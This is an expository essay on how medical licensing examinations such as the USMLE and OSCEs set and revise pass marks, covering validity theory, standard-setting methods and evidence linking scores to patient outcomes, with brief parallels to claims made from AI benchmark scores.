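# Tests of expert-level ability: how professional examinations and AI benchmarks set, check and revise the bar

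## What a pass mark and a claim of expertise assert

People must pass a licensing examination before they may practise a profession such as medicine or law. The body that runs the examination sets a pass mark, the score that separates pass from fail (testing specialists also call it a "cut score" or "passing standard"). Developers of artificial intelligence test their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Because many benchmarks reuse questions from human examinations, it is easy to confuse the claim that a model has passed a professional examination with the claim that it performs at the level of top experts.

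A pass mark sets a lower bar than a claim to match the top experts. Raymond, writing on job analysis for credentialing examinations, describes such tests as checks that candidates have mastered the knowledge, skills and abilities "deemed necessary" for work in a profession. Whoever passes knows enough to practise without undue danger to clients, and most working members of the profession met the same minimum standard years ago. A claim that a system matches the top experts places it near the upper end of a group whose ordinary members have already passed.

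### Why a floor says little about the ceiling

A licensing board has to decide about people near the pass mark, so it has good reason to concentrate its questions at that level. A question that nearly everyone at a given level answers correctly reveals almost nothing about how those people differ. Item response theory, the branch of statistics that relates a person's ability to the chance of answering each question correctly, quantifies this. In its simplest model, that chance is P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. Each question contributes P(1 − P) units of information about θ. This quantity peaks at 0.25 when ability equals difficulty and shrinks as ability rises above difficulty. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information.

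On an examination of 200 questions, all pitched at the pass mark, someone whose ability is at the mark gets 100 right on average, and someone one unit better gets 146. A person three units above the mark misses nine or ten questions, and a person four units above misses three or four. An extra unit of ability therefore adds 46 correct answers at the mark but only about six between three and four units above it, where a few careless slips or ambiguous questions can hide the difference. The standard error of the ability estimate rises from 0.14 at the mark to 0.53 four units above it. Real examinations mix difficulties, which reduces the effect, but a board that wanted to rank its best candidates would have to write many more hard questions than it needs for licensing.

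Among new doctors, though, differences in scores above the pass mark apparently reflect differences that matter to patients. Medical Xpress (2024) reported a study in which hospital patients of newly trained internists with top scores on the board certification examination had a lower risk of dying within seven days of admission, or of being readmitted. (The American Board of Internal Medicine, which develops the examination, employs some of the researchers, including the lead author.) Because the study compared new doctors, it doesn't show whether the examination can identify the best diagnosticians among doctors with twenty years of practice.

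The bars also call for different kinds of score. A criterion-referenced score compares a person with a fixed standard of knowledge or performance, so everyone may pass, or nobody. That standard should hold regardless of test form, time and location, according to *Standard Setting for High Stakes Exams*, a guide from HumRRO, an organisation that advises on such tests. A norm-referenced score compares a person with a group of other people, the norm group. It is usually given as a percentile, so someone at the 90th percentile scored above 90 per cent of the group. "Competent enough to practise" is a criterion-referenced claim, and people set the criterion through a documented procedure called standard setting. In the Angoff method, for example, judges estimate how a just-competent "borderline candidate" would do on each question. "As good as the top experts" is a norm-referenced claim, and it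 means little until someone names the experts and reports how they did on the same tasks, a measurement that benchmark designers call a human baseline.

### The two errors at any mark

A candidate's score would differ slightly with other questions, another marker or another day. Reliability is the consistency of scores over such repetitions of the test. Classical test theory defines it as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. A person's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions. The typical error in one person's score, called the standard error of measurement, is SD × √(1 − r), where SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores and r is the reliability.

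Suppose a standard deviation of 20 points and a reliability of 0.91, which gives a standard error of 6. If errors follow the usual bell curve, a candidate whose true score lies 6 points below the mark will pass about one sitting in six. Given three independent attempts, the same candidate has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once. (The arithmetic is no kinder to a developer who runs a model several times and reports the best run.)

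Any pass mark therefore lets through some people who are unfit and turns away some who are fit. Raising the mark reduces the first error and increases the second. Only better measurement near the mark reduces both, since candidates far from it are rarely misclassified even when the measurement error is large. Deciding how much of one error to accept in order to reduce the other requires a judgement about harm, which can't be settled by statistics. Judging whether a system has top expertise risks the same two errors, crediting a system that falls short or rejecting one that qualifies, but the mark for top expertise lies in the range where a licensing test is least accurate.

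A highly reliable test can still repeat the same mistake. If the answer key is wrong, the error recurs at every sitting and the scores are consistent but misleading, which is a failure of validity.

### What validity belongs to

Psychologists use the word construct for an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, such as clinical judgement. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. They were addressing a problem with the obvious way to check a test, which is to compare it with a criterion, an accepted measure of the same trait. For many traits, the criterion is no better than the test. A psychiatrist's rating of a patient as "rigid", for example, may rest on having watched the patient straighten a desk blotter.

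Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking many predictions drawn from what they called a nomological network, the set of laws that tie a construct to other constructs and, somewhere, to things people can observe. In their invented example, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an examination. X could measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. But X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results fit anxiety better than ambition. If a prediction had failed, the test, the theory of anxiety or the experiment could have been at fault. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a test developer can always blame the theory, and that "this way lies delusion" unless the developer goes on to do research with a better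 one.

The same test can therefore support one conclusion but not another. "One does not validate a test," Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "but only a principle for making inferences." Most later theory starts from this idea.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, combined the older "types" of validity into a single judgement about what scores mean and how people may justifiably use them, including the social consequences. He distinguished six aspects of that judgement (content, substantive, structural, generalisability, external and consequential) and two ways it can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow, as when a test of surgical competence omits manual skill. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something extraneous affects the scores. Wordy questions can lower the score of a candidate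 who knows the subject, and a reading passage the candidate already knows well can raise it. Similarly, an AI model can score higher because its training data included the test.

American professional practice has largely adopted this view. AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint rulebook of three associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, whose current English edition dates from 2014, treats validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular reading of scores for a particular use. It lists five sources of evidence:

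- Test content: do the questions represent the field, in the judgement of people who work in it?
- Response processes: do candidates, and the raters who mark them, think in the way the interpretation supposes?
- Internal structure: do the questions relate to one another as the theory of the construct predicts?
- Relations to other variables: do scores go with the measures and outcomes they should go with, and not with others?
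- Consequences of testing: do the promised benefits arrive, and does any harm trace back to a fault in what the test measures?

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this joint definition gives one name to two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether to use it for some purpose. Shepard (2016) defends the definition, arguing that test design starts from a context of use, so meaning and use form one idea rather than a sequence of steps. The disagreement matters little for a licensing board, which uses its scores mainly for one purpose. Cizek's separation seems more useful for AI benchmarks, because the same published score may be used in an advertisement, a forecast and a safety decision, and evidence about its meaning will not settle whether all three uses are justified.

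### A surgeon's written test, link by link

Cook and Hatala (2016) point out in *Validation of educational assessments* that a list of five sources of evidence does not tell anyone which evidence to collect first. Michael Kane's argument-based approach, set out at length in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013), addresses that gap. The tester first writes down the interpretation and use of the scores as a chain of inferences, each with its assumptions, then tests the most doubtful assumptions and finally judges whether the chain holds. Kane's four inferences are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. A written test for surgeons shows what each one requires.

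A pass mark depends first on sound scoring. Suppose a candidate reads about a patient with abdominal pain, chooses to operate at once, and earns a point. That point is evidence of the candidate's ability only if the answer key is right, the question is clearly worded and the candidate did not copy. Evidence that these conditions hold comes from question review and test security.

Next the board adds up 200 such points and treats the total as a sign of how the candidate would have done on all the other questions it might have asked. This step, called generalisation, depends on a plan that samples the field properly, enough questions, and reliability.

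Extrapolation is the inference from an examination result to performance in practice, and the evidence for it in surgery is mixed. In a study summarised by Physician's Weekly, vascular surgeons' board examination results did not correlate with deaths or cardiovascular complications among their patients, while more years of experience went with lower odds of both. But the American Board of Surgery's *General Surgery Recertification Exam Performance Associated With Subsequent Loss of License Actions* reports that general surgeons who failed their first recertification attempt later lost their licences at a higher rate. Both findings can be right, because the studies measured different outcomes and the vascular study recorded the examination only as pass or fail, which discards most of the information in a score. Beason, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Writing on the Wall*, also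 note that knowledge tests for orthopaedic residents only partly capture the problems of behaviour and professionalism that often lie behind serious trouble in practice.

The last inference is the decision to certify. Even an accurate measurement can be a poor basis for action. Cook and Hatala give the example of the prostate-specific antigen test. It is reliable and strongly associated with cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to needless biopsies and to treatment that often does not help. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* (2026) applied Kane's chain to a practical test, a checklist that surgeons complete on a working surgical robot. It found good support for scoring and generalisation and partial support for extrapolation. The evidence on the decision was too limited to justify accreditation,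 though sufficient for giving trainees feedback.

If a language model sits the surgeon's written examination, scoring may carry over, and so may generalisation if the questions are new to the model. Extrapolation does not. Researchers found any link between written scores and care in the theatre among people who had also spent years operating under supervision, and that training produced both their knowledge and their skill. A model can have the knowledge without the skill. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* (2022) states the general rule that validity evidence does not "travel" with a test. Its example, which concerns only humans, is that evidence that an examination can show whether medical students should pass a paediatrics placement would not justify using it to license paediatric residents.

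*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. It considers two claims about an imagined system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The first is that the system can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra. The paper considers this a reasonable inference, though that may be generous, since olympiad problems do not require university mathematics. The second is that the system has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. The paper finds the olympiad score much weaker support for this claim, because it goes much further beyond what the score measures. A system might well reason at that level, but an olympiad score would still be a poor way to show it. Such gaps seem to be common, since *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found weaknesses in almost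 all of the 445 language-model benchmarks it reviewed.

### A rival view: the attribute has to exist

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that traditional validity theory is mistaken. On this account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validity is therefore a property of the test itself, and evidence is only a way of finding out whether the test has it. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature is real and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract.

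Surgical competence may not be an attribute in this sense, but only a collection of knowledge and habits that surgeons tend to acquire together. A licensing board wants to keep dangerous people out of operating theatres, and testing a sample of necessary knowledge may be enough for that, even if no single attribute lies behind the scores. Kane's chain therefore suits the board's purpose better than Borsboom's two conditions.

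The requirement that the attribute cause the score matters more when someone claims that a system reasons like an expert, because that claim is about an attribute. If the system's score came from remembering the questions, then on Borsboom and colleagues' view the test did not measure reasoning in that system, even if the same test closely tracks reasoning in people.

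## How the US medical licensing examination sets and raises its pass mark

Graduates of American medical schools that grant the MD degree must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) before a state board will license them to practise. It has three parts, called Steps. Step 1 covers the sciences behind medicine, and students usually take it after about two years of medical school. In Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK), they apply what they know to descriptions of patients. Step 3 covers managing patients without supervision, and doctors take it during residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. The programme has dropped its practical examination, Step 2 Clinical Skills.

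Candidates sit the Steps on computers at test centres all year round, so they don't all see the same questions. Statisticians adjust the scores for differences in difficulty between versions, a procedure called equating, so a given score should represent the same proficiency whichever version a candidate sat. The programme reports Step 2 CK and Step 3 results on a three-digit scale. When it raised the Step 2 CK pass mark from 214 to 218 in July 2025, it was raising the proficiency required to pass rather than compensating for easier questions.

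### The 2025 review

The USMLE Management Committee sets the pass mark. Its members include people with experience on state medical boards, teachers from medical schools and residency programmes, practising doctors, residents and members of the public. The committee normally reviews each Step every three to four years.

Work on the 2025 review of Step 2 CK began in March and April, when panels of doctors and educators from outside the programme met to recommend a pass mark based on the content of the test. On 7 May, USMLE (2025) announced that the committee would review the mark in June and that any new mark would apply from 1 July. Along with the panels' recommendations, the committee had surveys asking residency directors, medical school teachers, state licensing representatives and examinees whether the existing mark was appropriate. It also had data on performance trends and an analysis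 of how precise the scores were and how that affected who passed. The committee raised the mark by four points, and USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025) announced the rise on 16 June. The announcement describes the procedure but leaves out the marks the panels recommended and the weight the committee gave to each kind of evidence, so outsiders can't check the decision.

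The previous rise in the Step 2 CK mark was slightly larger. The mark had stood at 209 since 2014, according to USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2022* (2022), and the committee raised it to 214 after panels met in February 2022. The USMLE announced that the Step 3 mark would 
rise from 198 to 200 in January 2024, again after a review by outside panels. Panels also reviewed Step 1 in September and October 2024, but the USMLE left that mark unchanged.

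### From judgements to a number

The panels mainly use a version of the Angoff method, named after the American testing specialist William Angoff. The Sheriff of Sodium's *How is the USMLE passing score set?* (2024) identifies the procedure as a modified Angoff run by the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which administers the USMLE. The Sheriff of Sodium is a blog by the paediatrician Bryan Carmody, a frequent critic of the examination. The judges first agree on a description of the borderline candidate. Each judge then reads the questions one at a time and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. To do this, judges can picture a hundred such candidates and estimate how many would get the question right.

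Suppose the judges' average estimates on five questions are 0.60, 0.70, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.65. These add up to 3.25, the number of questions the borderline candidate would get right on average. The pass mark is therefore 3.25 out of 5, or 65 per cent. Because scores on these questions are whole numbers, a candidate would need four correct answers to pass. On a 300-question test with the same average estimate, the pass mark would be 195, and statisticians would then find the matching point on the reporting scale.

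The National Board of Osteopathic Medical Examiners (NBOME) runs a parallel licensing examination for osteopathic doctors, who hold a DO degree instead of an MD. NBOME's *Standard Review Schedule* explains that the board adds up each judge's estimates and then averages the totals. This gives the same result as averaging the estimates for each question first, but the separate totals also show how far the judges disagree. If the totals of twelve judges on a 300-question test have a standard deviation of 12, the standard error of their average is 12/√12, or about 3.5 questions. A second, equally qualified panel could easily arrive at an average a few questions higher or lower.

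### Can judges estimate these chances?

Critics of the method doubt that judges can make these estimates accurately, because a doctor who has known an answer for twenty years may find it hard to imagine not knowing it. How much this matters depends on whether the errors cancel out. If the panel's estimate for each of 300 questions is off by about 0.15, in random directions, the error in the total is about 0.15 × √300, or 2.6 questions. But averaging does not remove an error that always runs in the same direction. If the judges expect just 0.05 too much on every question, the pass mark rises by 15 questions.

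Examiners can use item response theory to detect inconsistent judges. In the simple model from the previous section, a candidate with a 0.60 chance of a correct answer has an ability ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.4 units, above the question's difficulty. A judge who gives 0.60 to a question of difficulty 0 is therefore picturing a candidate of ability 0.4. If the same judge gives 0.50 to a question of difficulty 1, the implied ability is 1.0, so the judge isn't picturing the same candidate for both questions. This check can't show which ability is the right one, or whether a consistent judge is too harsh.

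Organisers usually modify the method to address the problem. After a first round of estimates, they show the judges how real candidates did on the questions, let them discuss the questions on which they disagree most, and ask for new estimates. Estimates tend to converge over repeated rounds. The Sheriff of Sodium's *A peek inside the USMLE sausage factory* (2019) raises the standard complaint that the performance data are likely to sway the judges. A judge who gave the borderline candidate a 0.50 chance of answering correctly will probably raise that estimate after learning that 90 per cent of all candidates got the question right.

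I think both sides have a point here, because an Angoff estimate mixes a prediction with a value judgement.

Data on real candidates show which questions people find hard, so they can correct the prediction, but they can't show how much a new doctor ought to know. Agreement among judges after several rounds is also weak evidence of this, because the judges may have deferred to the data or to a confident colleague. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (Cizek, 2025) teaches that a standard-setting procedure needs validity evidence of its own.

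### The Hofstee compromise

A panel that judges only the individual questions can set a pass mark that fails a third of the country's medical students. The Hofstee method, which the NBOME describes alongside Angoff, guards against this by asking each judge to consider the test as a whole and name the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept.

Suppose the averages are 60 and 70 per cent correct for the lowest and highest acceptable pass marks, and 2 and 12 per cent for the lowest and highest acceptable failure rates. The organisers draw a graph with the pass mark along the bottom and the failure rate up the side. They draw a straight line from the most lenient mark with the most failures (60, 12) to the strictest mark with the fewest (70, 2). They then plot the percentage of real candidates who would fail at each mark, a curve that rises with the mark. If 7 per cent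 of candidates score below 65, the curve crosses the line there, because the line is also at 7 per cent, and the pass mark is set at 65.

Sometimes the curve and the line never cross. If 20 per cent of candidates would fail even at a mark of 60, no mark satisfies the judges, and someone has to compromise. The method also makes the mark depend on who sits the test. A stronger group of candidates pushes the curve down, so it meets the line at a higher mark.

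The USMLE's surveys and trend data could have a similar effect, though the committee has not published a formula for combining them. The Sheriff of Sodium contends that the programme has set up a process that justifies one increase after another. Scores rose between the two Step 2 CK reviews. Michigan State University's *USMLE Board Scores* gives a national first-time average of 247 for 2021–22, and by 2024–25 the average was 250. The Step 1 review of late 2024, which left the pass mark unchanged, came after several years of falling pass rates. Both outcomes are consistent with a mark that follows candidates' performance, but also with the committee's explanation that it keeps the mark in line with what medical practice requires.

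### Wrong decisions near the mark

The four-point rise is smaller than the standard error of one person's score. USMLE guidelines give the standard error of the difference between two Step 2 CK scores as about 8 points. That difference combines two independent errors, so the standard error of a single score is about 8/√2, or 5.7 points.

If errors follow a bell curve, a candidate whose true score is 216 had a 64 per cent chance of passing when the mark was 214, and has a 36 per cent chance now that it is 218. The rise also affects candidates further from the pass mark. A candidate with a true score of 206, too low by either standard, used to pass about 8 per cent of the time and now passes about 2 per cent. A candidate with a true score of 226, good enough by either standard, used to fail about 2 per cent of the time and now fails about 8 per cent.

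These changes affect very different numbers of candidates, because far more score above the mark than below it. On a bell curve with an average of 250 and a standard deviation of 15, roughly the national figures for American MD students in 2024–25, scores near 226 are about twenty times as common as scores near 206. At those two levels, the higher mark will therefore wrongly fail many more competent candidates than it will stop incompetent ones. A board could still defend the higher mark on the grounds that a competent candidate who fails can try again, whereas an incompetent one who passes moves closer to a licence. That defence depends on how much a failed attempt harms the candidate, and the harm has grown.

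### What happened to the failure rate

Pass rates barely changed after the pass mark rose in 2022. According to USMLE's *Performance Data*, the first-time pass rate for students at American and Canadian MD schools fell from 99 per cent in 2021–22 to 98 per cent in 2022–23. For candidates from schools elsewhere, it fell from 89 to 88 per cent, then reached 90 per cent two years later.

Early figures for the 2025 rise show a larger change. USMLE's *Step 2 CK Interim School Report*, prepared for the University of Colorado, gives national results for first-time candidates from accredited MD schools between 1 July 2025 and 13 February 2026. Ninety-six per cent passed, against 98 per cent in the full year before, so the failure rate doubled. But the average score also fell, from 250 to 245. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, about 0.8 per cent of candidates score below 214 when the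 average is 250. Raising the mark to 218 increases that share to 1.6 per cent, lowering the average to 245 instead increases it to 1.9 per cent, and doing both increases it to 3.6 per cent. By itself, the higher mark probably accounts for less than half of the extra failures. The fall in the average may be temporary, since students who sit the test between July and February may differ from those who sit it in spring, and Canadian schools dropped out of the national group that year.

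The interim figures also leave out people from medical schools outside the United States, whom the pass mark affects most. In 2024–25, about 16,200 of them took Step 2 CK for the first time, and 10 per cent, or some 1,600, failed. About 22,200 American MD students took it, and 2 per cent, or fewer than 450, failed.

### Do higher scores go with better care?

Kane's chain of inferences, described in the previous section, needs a link between performance on the examination and performance in practice. John Norcini and colleagues supplied the best-known evidence for the USMLE in 2024. They matched the examination records of doctors in Pennsylvania to 196,881 hospital admissions for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each additional standard deviation in a doctor's average score across the Steps was associated with 5.5 per cent lower odds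 that a patient would die in hospital.

Patients of the same doctor, or in the same hospital, share many influences, and an analysis that handles this badly can make its results look more certain than they are. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data with a model that separates patients, doctors and hospitals. They kept 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals, and adjusted for factors including the patient's age, diagnosis and other illnesses. The odds of death were 6 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in the doctor's score, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 to 11 per cent. Because only 2.7 per cent of these patients died, that comes to about one fewer death among every 640 patients. The two studies agree, so the result held up under a better model, but the second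 is not an independent replication because it used the same patients and was also done by researchers at the NBME.

The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024) criticises the first study on several grounds, some of which apply to both. The most serious is that the data attribute each patient's survival or death to one doctor, although colleagues cover nights, specialists give advice and radiologists read the scans. Abulela and colleagues' own figures give this some support, since differences between doctors accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in the chance of dying and differences between hospitals for about 12 per cent. Another objection is that students with high scores get into better residencies and then better jobs, so their patients may benefit from the training or the hospital instead of from anything that the test measured. In the second study, patients of doctors who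 had graduated abroad had 17 per cent lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, a larger difference than the one associated with a whole standard deviation of examination score. This suggests that the data still reflect differences in doctors' patients or circumstances.

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) deals with part of the problem by comparing doctors within the same hospital. The study, which is the one behind the news report in the previous section, covered 6,898 newly trained hospital internists and 455,120 admissions of older patients. It used scores from the internal medicine board's certification test, which doctors take after the USMLE. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores had a 7-day death rate 8 per cent lower than patients of doctors in the bottom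 quarter. With an overall 7-day rate of 3.5 per cent, the difference is about one death in 360 admissions. At 30 days, the death rate was only 3.5 per cent lower for the top quarter. End-of-residency ratings from supervisors who had watched the same doctors work for years predicted none of the outcomes.

The association between written scores and survival appears in two sets of data and is small in both. Written scores predict other test scores far better than they predict survival. A 2023 review, *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, includes a study of trainee anaesthetists in which scoring one standard deviation higher on Step 2 CK was associated with scoring 0.59 of a standard deviation higher on a later written test. Some of that association may reflect test-taking skill.

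The mortality studies included only doctors who had passed. Abulela and colleagues point out that this probably makes the association look weaker than it is, because the people with the lowest scores never got a licence and are missing from the data. It also means that the studies provide little evidence about where the pass mark should be. A steady decline in deaths as scores rise does not favour a mark of 205, 214 or 225 over the others, and Abulela and colleagues did not look for a score at which risk changes. Scores between 209 and 213 were passes before July 2022 and fails afterwards. To test the effect of raising the mark, researchers could compare the patients of doctors who passed with those scores with the patients of doctors who scored just above 214, although they would need a great many admissions to detect a difference as small as the ones found so far.

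### Why Step 1 stopped reporting scores

Residency programmes receive far more applications than they can read closely, and for years many used Step 1 scores to decide whom to interview (Kracaw, Dizon and colleagues, *Predicting United States Medical Licensing Examination Step 2 Clinical Knowledge Scores*, 2021). The USMLE programme had built the test to show state boards who knew enough to go on. Using it to rank people who had comfortably passed meant relying on small differences that might be noise. According to the USMLE's guidance for Step 2 CK, two candidates probably differ in proficiency if their scores are at least two standard errors of difference apart. That is about 16 points, which is more than a standard deviation among American MD students.

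In February 2020 the bodies that govern the USMLE announced that Step 1 would report only a pass or a fail. The change took effect on 26 January 2022, the same day the pass mark rose from 194 to 196, as USMLE's *Change to Step 1 Passing Standard begins January 26, 2022* (2021) had announced. In a statement quoted by Saint James School of Medicine, the committee presented the new reporting as a first step towards wider changes in the system. According to USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring*, the committee will not express future Step 1 marks on the three-digit scale, so the public will no longer be able to see how far a revision moves the pass mark.

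Pass rates then fell. These are the shares of first-time candidates who passed Step 1, from the USMLE's performance data:

| Year | American and Canadian MD schools | Schools elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 98% | 87% |
| 2021 | 96% | 82% |
| 2022 | 93% | 74% |
| 2023 | 92% | 72% |
| 2024 | 91% | 73% |
| 2025 | 93% (American only) | 75% (including Canadian) |

The decline began in 2021, while Step 1 still had scores, so it can't be due only to students studying less when a high score earns them nothing. The number of first-time candidates from schools outside the United States and Canada nearly doubled between 2020 and 2022, from 11,742 to 22,030, and the newcomers may have been less well prepared. The two-point rise in the pass mark probably contributed as well.

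Residency programmes began ranking applicants by their Step 2 CK scores instead, which had much the same measurement error as the licensing scores they had used before. Jacobparayil, Ali and colleagues (2022) reported in *Predictors of Performance on the United States Medical Licensing Examination Step 2* that researchers had expected this change, because Step 2 CK now gave residency directors the quickest score to sort applicants by. By 2025 Murphy was warning students, in *What the higher Step 2 CK passing score means*, written for the American Medical Association (AMA), that their results could have "big implications" for where they trained.

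A pass/fail result can still be used to rank people. AMA's *Some specialties matched only residents who passed license exams on first try* uses national data to show that, in some specialties, every doctor who began residency in 2024–25 had passed on the first attempt. A capable student who scores below 218 on a bad day can retake the test and still become a doctor, but may not get into the specialty they wanted.

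## Why two countries dropped their clinical skills examinations

A written test can show whether a new doctor knows what to ask a patient with chest pain, but not whether the doctor asks it, listens to the answer and puts the stethoscope in the right place. Canada began testing these skills in a national licensing examination in 1992, and the United States began in 2004. Both countries stopped when the pandemic began in early 2020 and decided in 2021 not to resume.

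### From the bedside to the station

Examiners used to test clinical skill by watching candidates with real patients. In 1916 the NBME's first examination gave each candidate eighty minutes with one patient and twenty minutes with each of two others. *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody, 2021) reports that studies in the late 1950s found that performance in the board's bedside test correlated more with the examiner than with the candidate. The board dropped the test in 1964, and for the next forty years American students needed no clinical examination for a licence.

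*Assessment of Clinical Competence using Objective Structured Examination* (Harden, Stevenson and colleagues, 1975) introduced the format that made it possible to bring clinical examinations back. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates rotate through timed stations, often of five or ten minutes each. Many stations have a standardised patient, usually an actor, who presents the same illness in the same way to every candidate. An examiner ticks off specific actions on a checklist and usually adds a global rating, a single judgement of the whole performance such as "borderline" or "good". Because each candidate faces many tasks and several examiners, one harsh examiner or one easy patient matters less.

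*Set up and run an objective structured clinical exam* places the OSCE at the "showing how" level of Miller's pyramid, which ranks tests by what they assess, from lowest to highest: knowing facts, knowing how to use them, showing how, and what a doctor does in daily work. Canadian data suggest that written tests largely do not measure the "showing how" level. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007), doctors' scores for communicating with patients correlated only 0.14 with their written scores, or 0.23 after a correction for measurement error.

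### A pass mark from examiners' ratings

Judges who use the Angoff method have to imagine a borderline candidate, whereas OSCE examiners have just watched some. The borderline regression method takes advantage of this. At the medical school in *Standard setting made easy*, examiners give each checklist item 0, 1 or 2 points and rate the whole performance from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), with 2 as the borderline. Suppose a station has 15 items, so the maximum is 30 points, and five candidates do as follows:

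| Candidate | Global rating | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 16 |
| C | 3 | 15 |
| D | 4 | 22 |
| E | 5 | 27 |

The average rating is 3 and the average score is 18. Multiplying each candidate's distance from the average rating by their distance from the average score, then adding up the products, gives 40. Dividing this by the sum of the squared rating distances, which is 10, gives the best-fitting line a slope of 4. The line is score = 6 + 4 × rating. At the borderline rating of 2, the line gives a score of 14, which becomes the station's pass mark, and only candidate A falls below it.

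A simpler alternative, the borderline group method, sets the pass mark at the average score of the candidates rated borderline. Only B was rated borderline here, so the pass mark would be 16, and C would fail despite a satisfactory rating. The choice of method can matter as much in practice. *Comparing the cut score for the borderline group method and borderline regression* cites a study of 59 candidates in which 69 per cent passed by the group method and 92 per cent by regression. Examiners in that study could choose between two borderline ratings, and all twelve borderline candidates received the higher one, which raised the group average.

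Organisers then add up the stations' pass marks to set the pass mark for the whole examination. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* describes a version that also adds one standard error of measurement, which reduces lucky passes. With twelve stations at 14 points each, a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of 0.75, the standard error is 10 points, so the pass mark rises from 168 to 178.

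Regression has weaknesses too. *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories* questions the straight line's assumption that every step between ratings is the same size. The method also needs many candidates, and it depends on what examiners consider "borderline". In the example, examiners who rated about one step too generously would lower the mark by about four points.

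### How many stations are enough?

A doctor who manages an asthma attack well may be clumsy with a patient who refuses chemotherapy. Researchers use the term case specificity for this tendency of performance on one case to be a poor predictor of performance on the next. They measure it using generalisability theory, an extension of classical test theory that splits the variation in scores by source, such as candidates, cases and examiners.

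In the simplest version, V<sub>p</sub> is the variance in general skill between candidates, and V<sub>r</sub> is the variance in how each candidate does from case to case, after allowing for how hard each case is. Averaging over n cases divides V<sub>r</sub> by n, so the reliability is R = V<sub>p</sub>/(V<sub>p</sub> + V<sub>r</sub>/n). Rearranging gives the number of cases needed for a chosen reliability: n = [R/(1 − R)] × V<sub>r</sub>/V<sub>p</sub>.

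The Canadian examination of the mid-1990s had twenty cases but scored communication in only three or four of them, and the reliability of that score averaged 0.41. With 3.5 cases and that reliability, the formula gives a V<sub>r</sub> about five times V<sub>p</sub>, so candidates' communication scores on any two cases would correlate at only about 0.17. A reliability of 0.7 would take twelve cases, and 0.8 would take twenty. Tamblyn and colleagues recommended ten to fourteen, which would give a reliability of roughly 0.66 to 0.74.

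If candidates meet different cases but face the same pass mark, differences in case difficulty add further error, and the number rises again. Adding a new station with its own examiner helps more than adding a second examiner to an existing station, because it samples another case as well as another judge.

Examiners widely regard a reliability coefficient of 0.8 as sufficient for important decisions, but many OSCEs fall short. According to *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills*, most reported coefficients lie between 0.5 and 0.6. One test of surgical residents needed 38 stations over three hours to exceed 0.8, with less than five minutes for each. Improving reliability this way is expensive because every extra station needs a room, an actor and someone to mark.

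### The end of Step 2 Clinical Skills

Candidates in the American examination saw twelve standardised patients. *Making the grade* describes three parts that they had to pass at the same sitting: gathering and writing up clinical information, communication, and spoken English. Registration cost $975 when the examination launched in 2004. By 2020 it cost $1,300 for graduates of American schools and $1,600 for graduates of foreign ones. Candidates also had to pay for travel to one of a handful of cities.

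Osmosis' *USMLE® Step 2 CS and COMLEX-USA® Level 2-PE Canceled*, a company blog post, puts American students' pass rates above 90 per cent. Most of those who failed passed on the next attempt without further preparation, as one would expect if many first failures were due to measurement error. Tsichlis and colleagues cite an estimate that identifying one American student who failed more than once cost over $1.1 million. In 2016, a petition to end the test gathered over 16,000 signatures.

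The programme suspended the examination in March 2020, and that May it gave itself 12 to 18 months to bring back a version "appreciably better" than the old one. It gave up on 26 January 2021, citing the progress of the work and rapid change in medical education, practice and technology (USMLE, 2021). In a podcast from USMLE (2021), David Johnson of the Federation of State Medical Boards said that "no one single factor" had led to the decision, and named the pandemic, the cost and perceptions of the test's value as contributors. Chris Feddock, who ran the body that administered the test, described obstacles to an online version, including unreliable connections, supervision and unequal access.

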